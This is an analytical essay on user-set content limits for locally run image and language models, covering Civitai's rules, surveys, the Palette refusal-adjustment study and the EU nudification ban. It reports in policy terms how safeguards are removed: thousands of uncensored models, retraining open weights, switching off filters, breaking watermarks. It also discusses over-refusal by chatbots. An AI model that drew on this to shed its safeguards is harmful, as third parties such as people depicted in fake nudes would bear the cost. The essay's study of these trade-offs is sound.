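Since November, creators have been able to give a model one title, description and cover picture on civitai.com and different ones on civitai.red. Civitai checks the civitai.com listing for mature content, but both listings link to the same files. A parent who finds a checkpoint on civitai.com, the safe-for-work site, therefore can't assume that it won't generate adult images when run locally.

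### What people may upload to Civitai

A rating hides a picture from visitors who don't want it, whereas a hosting rule removes it for everyone, even adults who have chosen to see everything. In 2025, 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported that Civitai was making content based on real people harder to find and stopping creators from earning money from it. In the same announcement, Civitai banned content depicting incest, self-harm and some fetishes outright.

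Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced in May that the site would remove all models and images of real people, even those rated PG. The ban included fan art of film characters if it showed the actor, such as Harrison Ford as Indiana Jones. Wagner and Cetinic estimate that about 15% of the adapters in their data imitated particular people, which would be roughly 33,000 files. Many of these must have been harmless, but nobody can tell from a file whether people will use it to make birthday cards or fake pornography. Civitai said it might readmit some of these models if it could verify the consent of the person depicted.

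The rules have continued to change in 2026, sometimes becoming less restrictive. In September, according to Releasebot's notes, civitai.red dropped its rule against sexual content in a "mind-altered state", though it still prohibits drugs in sexual content and anything non-consensual. In October, civitai.red and civitai.com both added an explicit ban on violence against minors, with an exception for ordinary play and minor accidents. Civitai.com replaced a vaguer line about "dangerous, harmful or inappropriate situations" with this ban and a ban on sexual content involving minors in any style. The new wording should be easier for members to follow and for moderators to apply consistently.

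Communities only partly set these limits. Members rate pictures, but Civitai cited new laws and the demands of prospective payment partners when it announced its ban on depictions of real people. AI Horde is less exposed to pressure from payment companies because its rules forbid selling kudos.

### Who bears the cost when a limit fails

In July 2025, Civitai responded to a change in Stability AI's policy that forbade sexually explicit use of its models. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) explains that the site removed Stability AI's core models from its own image generator and took down pictures rated R or higher that people had made with them. But it left the model files available for download, so people could still run them at home.

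Visitors see pictures they had chosen to avoid when a display limit misses something, and creators lose viewers when it is too strict. Wagner and Cetinic cite evidence that automatic classifiers wrongly label pictures of women as explicit more often than pictures of men, so creators of harmless pictures of women probably lose the most viewers. These mistakes are usually easy to fix. In September 2026, Civitai corrected a fault that had kept some older PG pictures off civitai.com, and another that had stopped civitai.red from keeping visitors' browsing levels when they reloaded the page.

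When a generation limit fails, it affects the owner of the hardware as well as the person who receives the picture. If Tom's filter misses an explicit image, his own computer has made it, and he may have to explain that to the police if the image is illegal. A filter that blocks too much hardly affects him, but Lena has to wait for another worker or reword a harmless prompt. Companies that supply computing power are in Tom's position. In December 2023, 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* reported that OctoML, which then ran Civitai's image generator, had put its own filter on every picture. A Civitai community manager warned users that it would probably block safe images. OctoML later stopped working with Civitai.

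Distribution failures are the hardest to repair, because a site can't recall files that people have downloaded. Most of the harm falls on people who never used the site, such as a woman whose face someone has trained into a LoRA. The host may also lose revenue later. Civitai lost its card payments in May 2025, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*, and later reported that the number of people buying Buzz had more than halved. An overly broad ban deprives creators of their audience and users of a tool, though only on that site. According to TechTactician's guide, which lists six alternatives, some sites of this kind appeared in direct response to Civitai's removals.

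## Who uses these tools

Civitai and AI Horde publish their rules, but people who set limits on their own computers have no reason to tell anyone. No provider records what they type or which filters are on. There is therefore no direct data on how many people set limits, what they exclude, or how long they keep a filter running.

Some evidence of use comes from the pictures people post with their prompts, developers' discussions of which features their users need, and download counts on websites. Surveys record what people say they want, and most are about chatbots or social media. Many people who say in a survey that they want a filter may never set one up, because configuring it takes effort.

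### Negative prompts in published pictures

*Civiverse* (De Rosa Palmini, Wagner and Cetinic, 2024) covers 6,546,165 pictures that people posted on Civitai between October 2023 and April 2024. It includes 5.7 million unique negative prompts, about 87 for every 100 pictures. Using a negative prompt is close to standard practice among people who post there.

To see what people were excluding, the researchers split the prompts at the commas and kept the terms that appeared at least 500 times, about 11,000 in all. The most frequent were "bad anatomy" (2.01%) and "watermark" (1.85%), followed by "worst quality", "blurry" and "low quality". The 15 most common terms also include "extra limbs" and "bad hands", but none of them refers to nudity, violence or anything else that a content limit would normally cover.

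Nudity appears further down. The researchers sorted the terms into about 70 topics with a clustering program, and describe nudity as one theme within a larger group they call "body horror", which people use mainly to avoid badly drawn bodies. Many of the terms for breasts and genitals specify a size or colour, or describe the body part as missing, doubled or misaligned. Someone who excludes misaligned breasts may well want a better-drawn nude picture. "Severed limbs" belongs to the same group, so people probably use it more often to avoid bad anatomy than to limit gore.

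People also often exclude spiders, reptiles and wolves. For Ruth, "spiders" would be a real content limit. But the same part of the data also contains "rabbit ears" and "snake tongue". The researchers think people list these to keep animal features off human figures.

The study is good evidence that people use negative prompts, but only weak evidence that they use them to set content limits. The researchers separated the terms from their prompts, so the results can't show whether people who excluded nudity were making pictures for children or correcting one explicit picture. The 500-use cutoff also removed rare terms, which probably include the most personal limits. Someone with a phobia of jewellery might exclude "nose ring" once a day for a year without reaching 500 uses.

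A researcher could answer the question better with the same data, because each record includes the negative prompt, Civitai's rating and a scrambled username. They could look for people who exclude the same subject in every prompt, whatever they are generating, which would suggest a standing limit. The results would still include pictures made with Civitai's online generator as well as pictures made at home.

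### Why the share of explicit pictures says little about home users

Over the same seven months, the share of pictures rated above PG-13 rose from 55% to 73%. Meanwhile, the site grew from about 406,000 pictures in October to 1.85 million in April. The number rated PG or PG-13 nearly tripled, from about 182,000 to 502,000, while the number with higher ratings rose sixfold, from about 224,000 to 1.35 million.

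Wagner and Cetinic found that the trend continued in their larger collection of 40 million pictures. The share they class as "not safe for work" rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% at the end of 2024. In part of their analysis, they count everything above PG, including PG-13, so their percentages may not be strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

Both studies cover only what people chose to post, so they don't show that 80% of the pictures people make at home are explicit. A parent who makes dinosaur pictures for a child has little reason to upload them, while someone looking for an audience may have good reason to post explicit ones, which get more reactions on Civitai according to research cited by Wagner and Cetinic. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues also point out that DALL-E and Adobe Firefly have strict rules against explicit content, which may drive people who want it towards open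 models.

The ratings may be somewhat too high because the classifiers tend to over-flag pictures of women. Wagner and Cetinic's software identified more than six women for every man in a sample of about 40,000 pictures, so this error could noticeably raise the total.

These figures show that a large and active group of users doesn't want a limit on nudity. They contain almost no information about people who don't share their pictures, and most people with a personal content limit probably keep theirs private.

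### A checker that didn't work on new installations

InvokeAI's developers discussed the program's checker for sexual images in *feat: nsfw/watermark updates*, a GitHub pull request (a proposed code change that other developers review). The pull request's author reported that the checker didn't work on new installations. Another developer offered to help, writing that the checker and the program's watermarking feature had real uses "even if they aren't used all that frequently".

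This impression of one program comes from someone who works on it and hears from its users, but it isn't backed by figures. Fewer people will use a filter if it doesn't work when they first install the software, so low use doesn't necessarily mean low demand.

The attempted repair shows why such features are harder to maintain than they look. The author planned to have every picture checked automatically when InvokeAI saved it. But the program saves at least six intermediate versions when a user repaints part of a picture. If the checker blurred an early one, the program would build the rest of the edit on the blurred version.

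The author abandoned the idea and also concluded that users had to be able to control the checker from the program's interface rather than its configuration file.

### What a download count measures

Downloads of filters might seem to measure use more directly. Falconsai's *Fine-Tuned Vision Transformer (ViT) for NSFW Image Classification* is a small classifier that sorts pictures into "normal" and "nsfw". In June 2026, its page on Hugging Face, a large website for sharing AI models, showed 6,164,908 downloads over the previous month, about twice the monthly figure that Casper and colleagues give for OpenAI's language model gpt-oss-120b.

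But the same classifier had 50.8 million downloads in the 28 days to 14 February 2025, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE AI model tops 50 million monthly downloads* (2025). A change in how automated systems fetch the file is a more likely explanation for the seven-eighths drop over the next 16 months than users no longer filtering pictures.

According to *Models Download Stats*, Hugging Face measures a model's downloads by counting requests for one or more of its files, often a small configuration file. The count includes HEAD requests, which ask for information about a file without fetching it. Hugging Face's documentation on download records says the figures "are not deduplicated by user".

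Download counts are not a reliable measure of how many people use a tool. Someone who downloads a classifier once and uses it for three years adds one to the count, while a company that starts 1,000 fresh servers a day, each of which requests the file once, adds about 30,000 a month. The number of users can also exceed the count, because people can copy the file from each other or get it from another site. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) avoided some of these problems by using Hugging Face's internal records, which remove duplicates and are more precise than the public figures.

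A download also doesn't show what someone uses the filter for. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models on Hugging Face, says only that one detector of explicit images is "perhaps used for content moderation and compliance". Much of the use of Falconsai's classifier is unrelated to local models. The falcons-ai listing on Replicate, a hosted service that runs the classifier on its own computers, shows 154.8 million runs. Many of those runs may have checked photographs that people uploaded to a website.

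Download figures for guard models also don't show who uses them or why. A download of gpt-oss-safeguard could come from a family writing a policy about bedtime stories or from a company testing it on customer complaints. These counts can show that filters are easy to get and that many systems request them. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) lists 3,471 original language models with their safeguards removed and 8,164 repackaged copies, all published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026. Those figures count model pages and don't measure how many people use the models.

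### Most people want some control over a chatbot's instructions

Interest in personal limits appears higher in the surveys than in the evidence of use. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) surveyed 109 people about chatbots' system prompts. Of the participants, 78.9% wanted some influence over the prompts, 12.8% wanted none, and 8.3% preferred to know how the prompts were designed.

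People wanted to exercise that influence in different ways. The largest group, 20.2%, wanted to set preferences without writing the prompt from scratch. Another 14.7% wanted to choose between ready-made options, and 13.8% wanted the prompt to adapt to them automatically. Only nine people (8.3%) wanted to edit it without restrictions. One participant explained, "I do not want to act as a developer for the AI".

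Owners of local models get unrestricted editing. Tools with simple choices, such as the four strengths of Safe Latent Diffusion or a profile with a list of banned categories, fit these participants' preferences better. If most people share those preferences, few will use a blank box for a written policy, however well the guard works.

The survey is limited evidence about restraint. A system prompt also sets a chatbot's tone and role, so someone who wants to influence it may mainly want shorter answers. Some may want fewer limits, and one participant complained that a chatbot refused innocent requests. The participants were also keen users, with 44% using AI at least daily, and the questions weren't about local models.

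### Personal settings or a ban for everyone

For *Do Users Want Platform Moderation or Individual Control?* (2023), Jhaver and Zhang asked 984 American adults directly about content limits on social media, in a survey that began in November 2022. Participants said whether they supported a platform-wide ban and whether they supported a setting that each user could adjust, and then had to choose between the two.

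| Content | Support a platform-wide ban | Support personal settings | Prefer personal settings if they must choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 72.8% | 69.9% | 52.4% |
| Violence | 73.1% | 72.6% | 52.0% |
| Sexually explicit content | 66.2% | 72.1% | 55.3% |

Most people supported both, so the last column makes them look more divided than they are. Jhaver and Zhang conclude that people prefer to control moderation themselves, but that preference is clearly above half only for sexual content. With 984 participants, the margin of error is about three percentage points either way, so the results for hate speech and violence are compatible with an even split.

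The personal setting also ranged from "no moderation" to "a lot of moderation", so a person who wanted to see everything could choose it and turn moderation off. Some of the 52% to 55% who chose it therefore wanted the freedom to have no limit.

Participants thought hate speech influenced other people more than themselves, rating its influence at 5.28 for others and 3.89 for themselves on a seven-point scale. The gaps were similar for violence and sexual content. Each extra point of perceived influence on others lowered the odds of choosing personal settings by about 26% for hate speech, 25% for violence and 14% for sexual content. Strong supporters of free speech had roughly two to three times the odds of choosing personal settings.

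These results make sense if people see a personal setting as a way to manage their own feed and a ban as a way to protect everyone else. An adult who turns on a nudity filter at home wants only to manage what they see themselves, while a parent who sets one up for a child also wants to protect someone else.

Other surveys show how much the answers depend on the question. The University of Oxford's *Majority support moderation on social media platforms, global survey shows* reports that most people want platforms to restrict harmful content such as physical threats and defamation. Most of Jhaver and Zhang's participants also supported bans. In an international survey described in RealKM's *Brain power* (2025), 35% of respondents thought platforms should take the lead in making social media safer, 31% named individual users and 30% named governments. The respondents who named individual users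 may not have changed any settings themselves.

People who are often the target of abuse have a stronger reason to want personal filters. In *Take the Power Back*, Luther, Heuer and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study with 40 activists in Germany who had experienced hate speech. Participants answered several rounds of questions and saw a summary of the group's earlier answers. The activists most wanted personal moderation for conversations and for feeds that an algorithm selects. For conversations, where they knew what kind of abuse to expect, they more often wanted to specify what to filter themselves. For feeds, they wanted automatic filters that needed little setup.

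The activists also wanted to see and reverse a filter's decisions. A local filter could allow this by keeping blocked stories in a folder for an adult to review. However, the researchers had asked them to imagine an app that often failed to remove hate speech, and told them not to worry about what was technically possible. Their answers therefore describe an ideal tool and can't be used to predict how many people would put up with a real one.

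### What parents want, and what they do

Parents are the most obvious people to set limits for someone else. For *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*, Driscoll, Vucharatavintara and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 parents of children aged 6 to 18. They showed the parents up to 12 invented exchanges between a child and a chatbot and asked what they would change.

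Fourteen parents wanted the chatbot to refuse some requests or leave certain things out, but 19 wanted it to correct the child's understanding, for example by explaining why a request was a problem. Seventeen wanted it to ask what the child meant or offer emotional support, and 16 wanted it to direct the child to a parent or another source of help.

One of the exchanges closely resembles the family's problem with bedtime stories. A child asks for a realistic story in which they hurt someone, and the chatbot writes about guilt and emotional harm without graphic violence. One parent thought it shouldn't have written any story. Another thought the story might suit a teenager but not a nine-year-old. A gore filter would have satisfied neither parent, because it would have allowed the story.

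A written instruction could cover much of what these parents asked for, including simpler language for younger children, but tools that only block or refuse could not. Most also wanted an alert when a child asked about something worrying. None of these tools provides one unless someone connects it to a notification system.

The researchers chose exchanges because they had divided an earlier group of parents. This was a good way to bring out differences, but it may overstate how often parents would disagree about ordinary requests. The study also had only 24 participants, too few for the counts to represent parents in general.

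Of the 21 parents in the study whose child had used a chatbot, 11 said they monitored or adjusted that use, though "monitored" may mean no more than an occasional look over the child's shoulder. The commercial controls available to parents are mostly coarse. For example, Google lets parents switch its Gemini chatbot on or off for a child, and Apple lets them block ChatGPT on its devices.

Some parents can't set limits because they don't know their children use generative models. Driscoll and colleagues cite a survey in which 64% of parents didn't know that their teenager had used generative AI. A model on a teenager's own laptop would be even easier to overlook, because there is no account for a parent to link to and no subscription on the family's bill.

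### Schools and religious groups

AI Horde's educator accounts show that its operators wanted schools to use the network and thought they would need a compulsory filter, but not how many schools have such accounts. A school that runs a model on its own server would leave even less of a public record. A survey of the staff who manage school computers could establish whether they run any models locally, who wrote the rules, and whether anyone has recently checked that the filter still works.

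Religious groups have a plausible motive to use these tools. Driscoll and colleagues mention lawsuits that accuse chatbot developers of denigrating cultural or religious values, and the parents they interviewed wanted answers that fitted their family's values. A congregation with similar concerns could run a local model with its own rules, but this motive doesn't show that any congregation has done so.

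The most widely available filters would also be a poor fit. Falconsai's classifier can flag a nude, but it has no category for pictures that mock a sacred figure, and it may well flag a Renaissance painting of Adam and Eve that the congregation would happily display. Such a group would need a guard model with a written policy, which its members would first have to agree on.

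## Whether user-set limits support or weaken developers' safeguards

Supporters of user-set limits usually start from value pluralism, the view that reasonable people and communities hold different values, so one set of limits can't suit them all. A congregation, for example, might write its own rules for a local model. Critics worry about people who choose to have no limits and developers who leave safety to their users.

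### The case for choosing your own limits

In *Uncensored Models* (2023), the programmer Hartford defends publishing language models without their refusals. He agrees that a public chatbot should resist dangerous questions, but he objects to refusals in models that people run themselves. Many developers had trained open models on ChatGPT's answers, so the models had also learned ChatGPT's refusals, which he thinks mostly reflect American law and popular culture. He argues that Christians, Muslims, Democrats and Republicans should each be able to have a model that suits them. A novelist may also need help writing a cruel character, and Hartford thinks software on his own computer should do what he asks, as his toaster does.

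He calls his alternative "composable alignment". Each group would add its own limits to a shared model, which he believes must start with none.

Wang and Göksel, in *AI Alignment Is Censorship*, describe all alignment as censorship by companies and the states that influence them. Before the 2024 US presidential election, for example, OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to refuse general questions about voting procedures, including registration and voting by mail. Wang and Göksel accept that some censorship is justified, but want companies to disclose what they suppress and let people challenge it. This is a good argument for scrutinising developers' limits, but a weaker one for removing them all. By their definition, a limit that someone sets on their own computer isn't censorship.

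Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to make models serve people with different values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three versions. A model could present the range of reasonable answers, answer from a perspective the user chooses, or give each answer as often as people in some population would. User-set limits are closest to the second version, since the user chooses the values the model should follow.

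In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) objects to training models on average preferences. If 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats, everyone gets a direct model. Content limits have the same problem, since a gore filter set for the average user is too strict for a horror writer and too lax for a seven-year-old.

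Gârbacea would limit what users can adjust, however. Under "bounded personalization", people could freely choose features such as tone and length. They could also adjust how a model handles sensitive topics, with safeguards such as transparency. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection against harm to third parties would stay the same for everyone. The main test is whether a choice mostly affects the user or other people.

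That test easily separates Ruth's dislike of spiders from a forged nude of a neighbour. It is less clear for content that mainly endangers the person asking for it, such as advice on extreme dieting. Gârbacea's summary of the universal limits mentions only harm to third parties, but the accompanying text adds harm to users. The broader version would allow a developer to overrule adults about what they read. The proposal also needs someone to enforce the universal limits, and a local model has no provider to do so.

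### Whether composable alignment needs an unrestricted model

Hartford's claim that the shared model must have no limits is easy to test. Let D be the set of requests a model already refuses, and U the set its user wants it to refuse. If the user adds limits and they work perfectly, the model refuses everything in either set:

refused = D ∪ U

If a user wants to block everything the developer blocks, the user only has to add any further limits they want. But if the developer blocks something the user wants, adding limits won't make the model produce it, so someone has to loosen the developer's safeguards.

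Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *PALETTE* that user-set limits can both support and weaken developers' safeguards. Their system, Palette, adjusts a model's refusals to suit particular users. They tested it on Llama 2 7B with three invented roles, each with its own rules. The game developer's rules, for example, allow mild verbal violence in dialogue but forbid graphic violence.

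| Role | Allowed requests answered, before → after | Forbidden requests refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Game developer | 46.0% → 88.0% | 97.9% → 95.8% |
| Arab publisher | 100% → 100% | 34.5% → 86.2% |
| Public prosecutor | 66.7% → 88.2% | 100% → 100% |

The original model already answered every request the publisher allowed. It also answered most of the requests the publisher ruled out, on topics such as pork and alcohol, so the publisher only needed to add limits. The game developer and the prosecutor needed a looser model, but they didn't need an unrestricted one, because Palette starts with a model that refuses harmful requests and changes its behaviour only on selected subjects.

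Hartford is therefore right that some people need a way to loosen a model's limits, but wrong that composable alignment has to start from a model without any. For people who only want to add limits, an unrestricted model is a worse starting point. Parents who write a rule about wounds may not think to write one about encouraging self-harm. The developer's judgement still applies to subjects the parents forgot, but only if they start from the developer's model.

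### Harm to other people and shifted responsibility

User-set limits protect people from content they don't want to see, but they don't protect a woman whose former partner uses a local model to make fake nudes of her, because he controls the filters. Hartford says users are responsible for what they do with a model's output, as they are for what they do with a knife, a car or a lighter. Holding the former partner responsible afterwards doesn't protect her. Cars are also more tightly controlled, since most countries require drivers to have a licence and insurance, while anyone can download a model without either.

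The 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports a steep rise in misuse incidents, particularly cyberattacks, "nudification" (making fake nude images of real people) and other sexual abuse material. It also says that powerful open-weight models are implicated in many misuse incidents. People have published thousands of models with the safeguards removed, which shows that some users reject the developer's limits altogether.

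Another worry is that developers will use adjustable limits as an excuse. In 2021 Intel demonstrated Bleep, a tool that filters abuse out of game voice chat, with a slider for each category of abuse, such as misogyny. Jhaver and colleagues describe the divided reaction. A trans woman who played games welcomed the chance to block abuse without muting people one at a time. One critic objected to treating racism as a setting to turn up and down, and another asked why users should have to do the filtering.

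Most of the social media users Jhaver and colleagues interviewed thought platforms should remove at least the worst content themselves. Two pointed out that children and people who struggle with technology may be unable to configure a filter. Many participants also wanted personal settings, which they saw as an addition to the platform's own moderation.

A developer of local models could shift responsibility to users by publishing a model with few safeguards and offering a guard model as a separate download. Casper and colleagues list three companies that have released guard models alongside their open-weight models: Alibaba (Qwen3Guard), IBM (Granite Guardian) and Nvidia (NemoGuard). Casper and colleagues consider these meaningful contributions, and releasing a guard doesn't show that a developer neglected the model's own safeguards. But a guard protects only people who know about it and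 install it.

### Accidental and intentional harm

In *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar argue that the training developers use to make language models refuse harmful requests has largely stopped chatbots from producing abuse for people who didn't ask for it. They say this training also helps against casual misuse, but is pointless against anyone who can write code or has even a small budget, because such a person can have an open model retrained. They conclude that society should prepare for models without safeguards by defending likely targets, such as social media and software.

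If they are right, letting users choose their own limits gives determined criminals little they didn't already have. User-set limits and developers' safeguards both help prevent accidents. A developer can prevent the accidents that nearly everyone would dislike, while Ruth can exclude spiders, which few developers would think to do.

The argument is weaker on casual misuse. It assumes that ordinary people use finished products and lack the time or expertise to install an open model and tinker with it. But installation has become much easier (Willison's laptop model was a single file), and some finished products are now built for misuse, such as nudification websites. A teenager might make a fake nude of a classmate if it took two clicks, but not if it took a weekend. A developer safeguard that is merely tedious to remove could stop this teenager, while a user-set limit could do so only if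 a parent controlled the machine.

Narayanan and colleagues also say that if a chatbot produces something harmful only after a user has tricked it, much of the blame belongs to the user. They add that developers can use this defence only if they have first prevented the same output from appearing by accident. A developer who turns a filter on by default can reasonably say that an adult who switched it off made a choice, but a developer who left the filter as an optional download can't say that when a child gets a gory picture from a harmless prompt. Adjustable limits are therefore compatible with a developer's responsibility if the defaults protect people who never open the settings.

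### What a second filter adds

Suppose an image model comes with a filter that misses 10% of unwanted pictures, and its owner adds another filter with the same miss rate. A picture gets through only if both filters miss it:

share missed by both = m₁ × (share of the first filter's misses that the second also misses)

Here m₁ is the first filter's miss rate. If the two filters' mistakes are independent, the second misses 10% of what the first missed, and the combined miss rate is 0.10 × 0.10 = 1%. If both filters miss exactly the same content, the second catches nothing new and the combined miss rate stays at 10%.

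Most pairs of filters probably fall somewhere between. For two filters with the same miss rate m, the combined rate is

m² + ρ × m(1 − m)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With m = 0.10, the result is 1% when ρ = 0, 5.5% when ρ = 0.5 and 10% when ρ = 1.

Using two filters increases false alarms, because either one can block a harmless picture. If each wrongly blocks 5% of harmless pictures and their mistakes are independent, a harmless picture passes both 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time, so the pair blocks 9.75%. The table applies these rates to 1,000 pictures, of which 20 are unwanted.

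| Filters | Unwanted pictures missed (of 20) | Harmless pictures blocked (of 980) |
|---|---|---|
| One filter | 2 | 49 |
| Two, with independent mistakes | 0.2 | about 96 |
| Two, with the same mistakes | 2 | 49 |
| Two, with the same blind spots but independent false alarms | 2 | about 96 |

In the last row, the owner gets twice the false alarms and no extra protection. This could easily happen to someone who wants to avoid gore. Stable Diffusion's original checker and Falconsai's classifier both target sexual content, so using them together would still let most bloody pictures through, and each would block some harmless ones. A guard model with a written policy on wounds would be a much better second filter.

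An owner can check whether a second filter helps by running it on unwanted pictures that the first one missed. If the first filter misses 10% of unwanted pictures and the second catches 15 out of 20 of those misses, the combined miss rate is about 2.5%.

Even if the two filters make mistakes independently, the second blocks about 26 more harmless pictures for each extra unwanted one it catches. This ratio is much better for a volunteer whose users seek forbidden content. If 250 of the 1,000 pictures are unwanted, one filter lets 25 of them through, while two filters let through two or three and block about 36 more harmless pictures.

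The extra false alarms can also weaken the developer's safeguard if they annoy people into switching everything off. Suppose a share q of owners do this, and the rest keep both filters. The average miss rate is then

q × 100% + (1 − q) × 1%

This exceeds the original 10% once q, the share of owners who give up, is above about 9%, so above that level adding the second filter makes things worse on average. Replacing the developer's filter is also riskier than adding to it, because the owner's filter may not cover everything the developer's did.

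### Three ways to divide control

Most proposals for combining developers' and users' limits follow one of three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who can add limits | Who can loosen them | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed floor with adjustable limits above it | The user | The user, but never below the floor | Someone who can enforce the floor |
| Relaxation for authorised users | The user or the provider | The provider, after checking credentials | Reliable checks and precise loosening |
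| Full user control | The user | The user | The user's conduct and the law |

Gârbacea's bounded personalisation and AI Horde's network-wide ban on child sexual abuse material are examples of the first arrangement. This arrangement gives people with different values a lot of freedom while protecting third parties. But whoever sets the floor can raise it too far, as OpenAI's rule about voting questions shows. Gârbacea suggests setting the floor through open deliberation and letting people contest the result, much as legal systems set rules for people who disagree about values.

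Palette is designed for the second arrangement. Tan and colleagues give the example of a question about samples of the Nipah virus, which might be dangerous from a member of the public but legitimate from a vaccine researcher. For each sensitive subject, the provider trains an adapter (a LoRA) that reduces refusals on that subject and is meant to leave refusals on other subjects unchanged. The provider checks a person's credentials, then loads the adapters that person may use. Ten subjects give 1,024 possible combinations, but the provider needs only ten adapters because it can add them together. CoSA also leaves changes to authorised users.

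The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B refused expert-level questions in three fields, and harmful requests in general, after Tan and colleagues authorised one field at a time.

| Authorised field | Chemistry | Biology | Cybersecurity | General harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 93.3% | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Chemistry | 7.2% | 75.2% | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| Biology | 87.7% | 10.1% | 97.5% | 95.4% |
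| Cybersecurity | 93.5% | 85.4% | 2.9% | 85.2% |

Palette worked well at loosening refusals in the chosen field, but it also loosened some outside it. With chemistry authorised, the model also answered about a quarter of the biology questions, and authorising cybersecurity weakened refusals of general harmful requests. Few of the answers outside the authorised field were correct, however. Across the six pairings of an authorised field with another field, the model answered 7% of the unauthorised field's questions correctly, compared with 41% for Lee and colleagues' conditional steering.

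Tan and colleagues assume that the provider has already verified each user, and acknowledge that verification is an unsolved problem. Palette also depends on keeping the adapters on the provider's computers. If a verified user could download one, they could share it with anyone who has the same open-weight model. Palette therefore can't simply be moved to a home computer, although a university could run it on a server that only its administrators control.

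In practice, owners of local models have full control over content limits. This suits Hartford's novelist, who doesn't need credentials to write about murder. It also provides some protection against the political pressure that worries Wang and Göksel, since neither a company nor a government can quietly change a file already on someone's disk. But it doesn't protect third parties. This matters little for spiders, swearing or invented battles, because the choice mostly affects the person making it. For fake nudes of real people, a fixed minimum safeguard is clearly better, even if a skilled owner can bypass it.

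### What the law leaves to users

The law can set minimum limits where software can't. According to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), an EU ban on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images took effect on 2 December 2026. The ban is part of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence.

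The AI Act's new provision on intimate images, quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), covers realistic pictures, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. It sets different tests for providers, who put a system on the market, and deployers, who use one.

A provider breaks the ban if its system is intended to make such material. The provider of a general image model can also break it if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that doesn't require "significant technical modification", and the system lacks adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

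Whether a deployer breaks the ban depends only on their purpose. Someone who uses an image model to draw landscapes doesn't break it just because the model could also produce a fake nude.

It is less clear whether the ban covers people who make such images privately. Alexandersson (2026) says in a Swedish commentary, *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, that it applies to private individuals. But the AI Act's original definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. The ban may therefore not cover them, although national criminal law still can.

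Alexandersson explains that the AI Act's usual exemption for open-source software doesn't apply to banned systems. Someone who modifies a general model and offers a finished system for making this material may be covered, but it isn't clear that someone who only distributes open weights is.

The phrase "significant technical modification" could also matter a great deal for local models. Turning off a bundled filter with one setting is hardly significant, so a developer may struggle to argue that such a filter reliably prevents misuse. Training a model on new pictures is more likely to count as significant. If regulators read the phrase this way, the ban will favour safeguards in the weights over filters that users can switch off. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of safeguards, but a developer can't detect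 abuse on a computer it has no access to. The European Commission's draft guidelines may settle some of the uncertainty. They are open for consultation until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

On 3 December, one day into the ban, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. Enforcement has barely begun, so it is too early to judge the ban, but the report shows that making a finished product illegal does not by itself remove it.

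The ban leaves users most of the choices discussed in earlier sections, such as whether to filter gore, alcohol or spiders and whether to generate erotic fiction about invented adults. Like Gârbacea's proposal, it sets the limit at content that harms other people.

Some licences also require a particular safeguard. In 2025, Black Forest Labs' non-commercial licence for FLUX.1 dev required users to run a content filter or review the output manually. Terms can differ between versions, so owners need to read the licence for the model they use.

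Such a clause makes it a legal duty to use a filter that the owner controls. It is most likely to influence businesses and websites, because they operate in public and have something to lose. At home, nobody else can see whether the filter is on, and someone who plans to make illegal images is unlikely to worry about breaching a licence.

### What developers can still do

Developers lose control of a model when they publish its weights, so their best opportunities to add safeguards come before release. The Singapore Consensus calls filtered training data the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove afterwards, although it holds up better for technical knowledge than for content such as nudity. Casper and colleagues cite a filtering method that used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model but also discarded many harmless documents.

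Developers can also train a model to resist later changes. Researchers who propose such methods often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but in other researchers' tests the best methods have lasted only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. These figures aren't directly comparable, since one step can use several examples. More resistant methods tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Partial resistance could still help people who want limits, because it might prevent a hobbyist's harmless fine-tuning from accidentally weakening a safeguard.

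A staged release lets a developer find problems while it can still fix them. The developer can give a small group access first, watch for unexpected uses and improve the safeguards before publishing the weights. It can also keep part of the model on its own server for a time and let users run the rest. This slows the model down because the two parts have to communicate constantly. Researchers also don't yet know how easily an attacker could reconstruct the withheld part.

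After release, a developer can try to trace copies of its model with a watermark, a hidden signal in the weights or the output. This could help enforce a licence or identify the source of a harmful version. But quantisation, fine-tuning and merging can make existing watermarks undetectable, and hobbyists routinely do all three.

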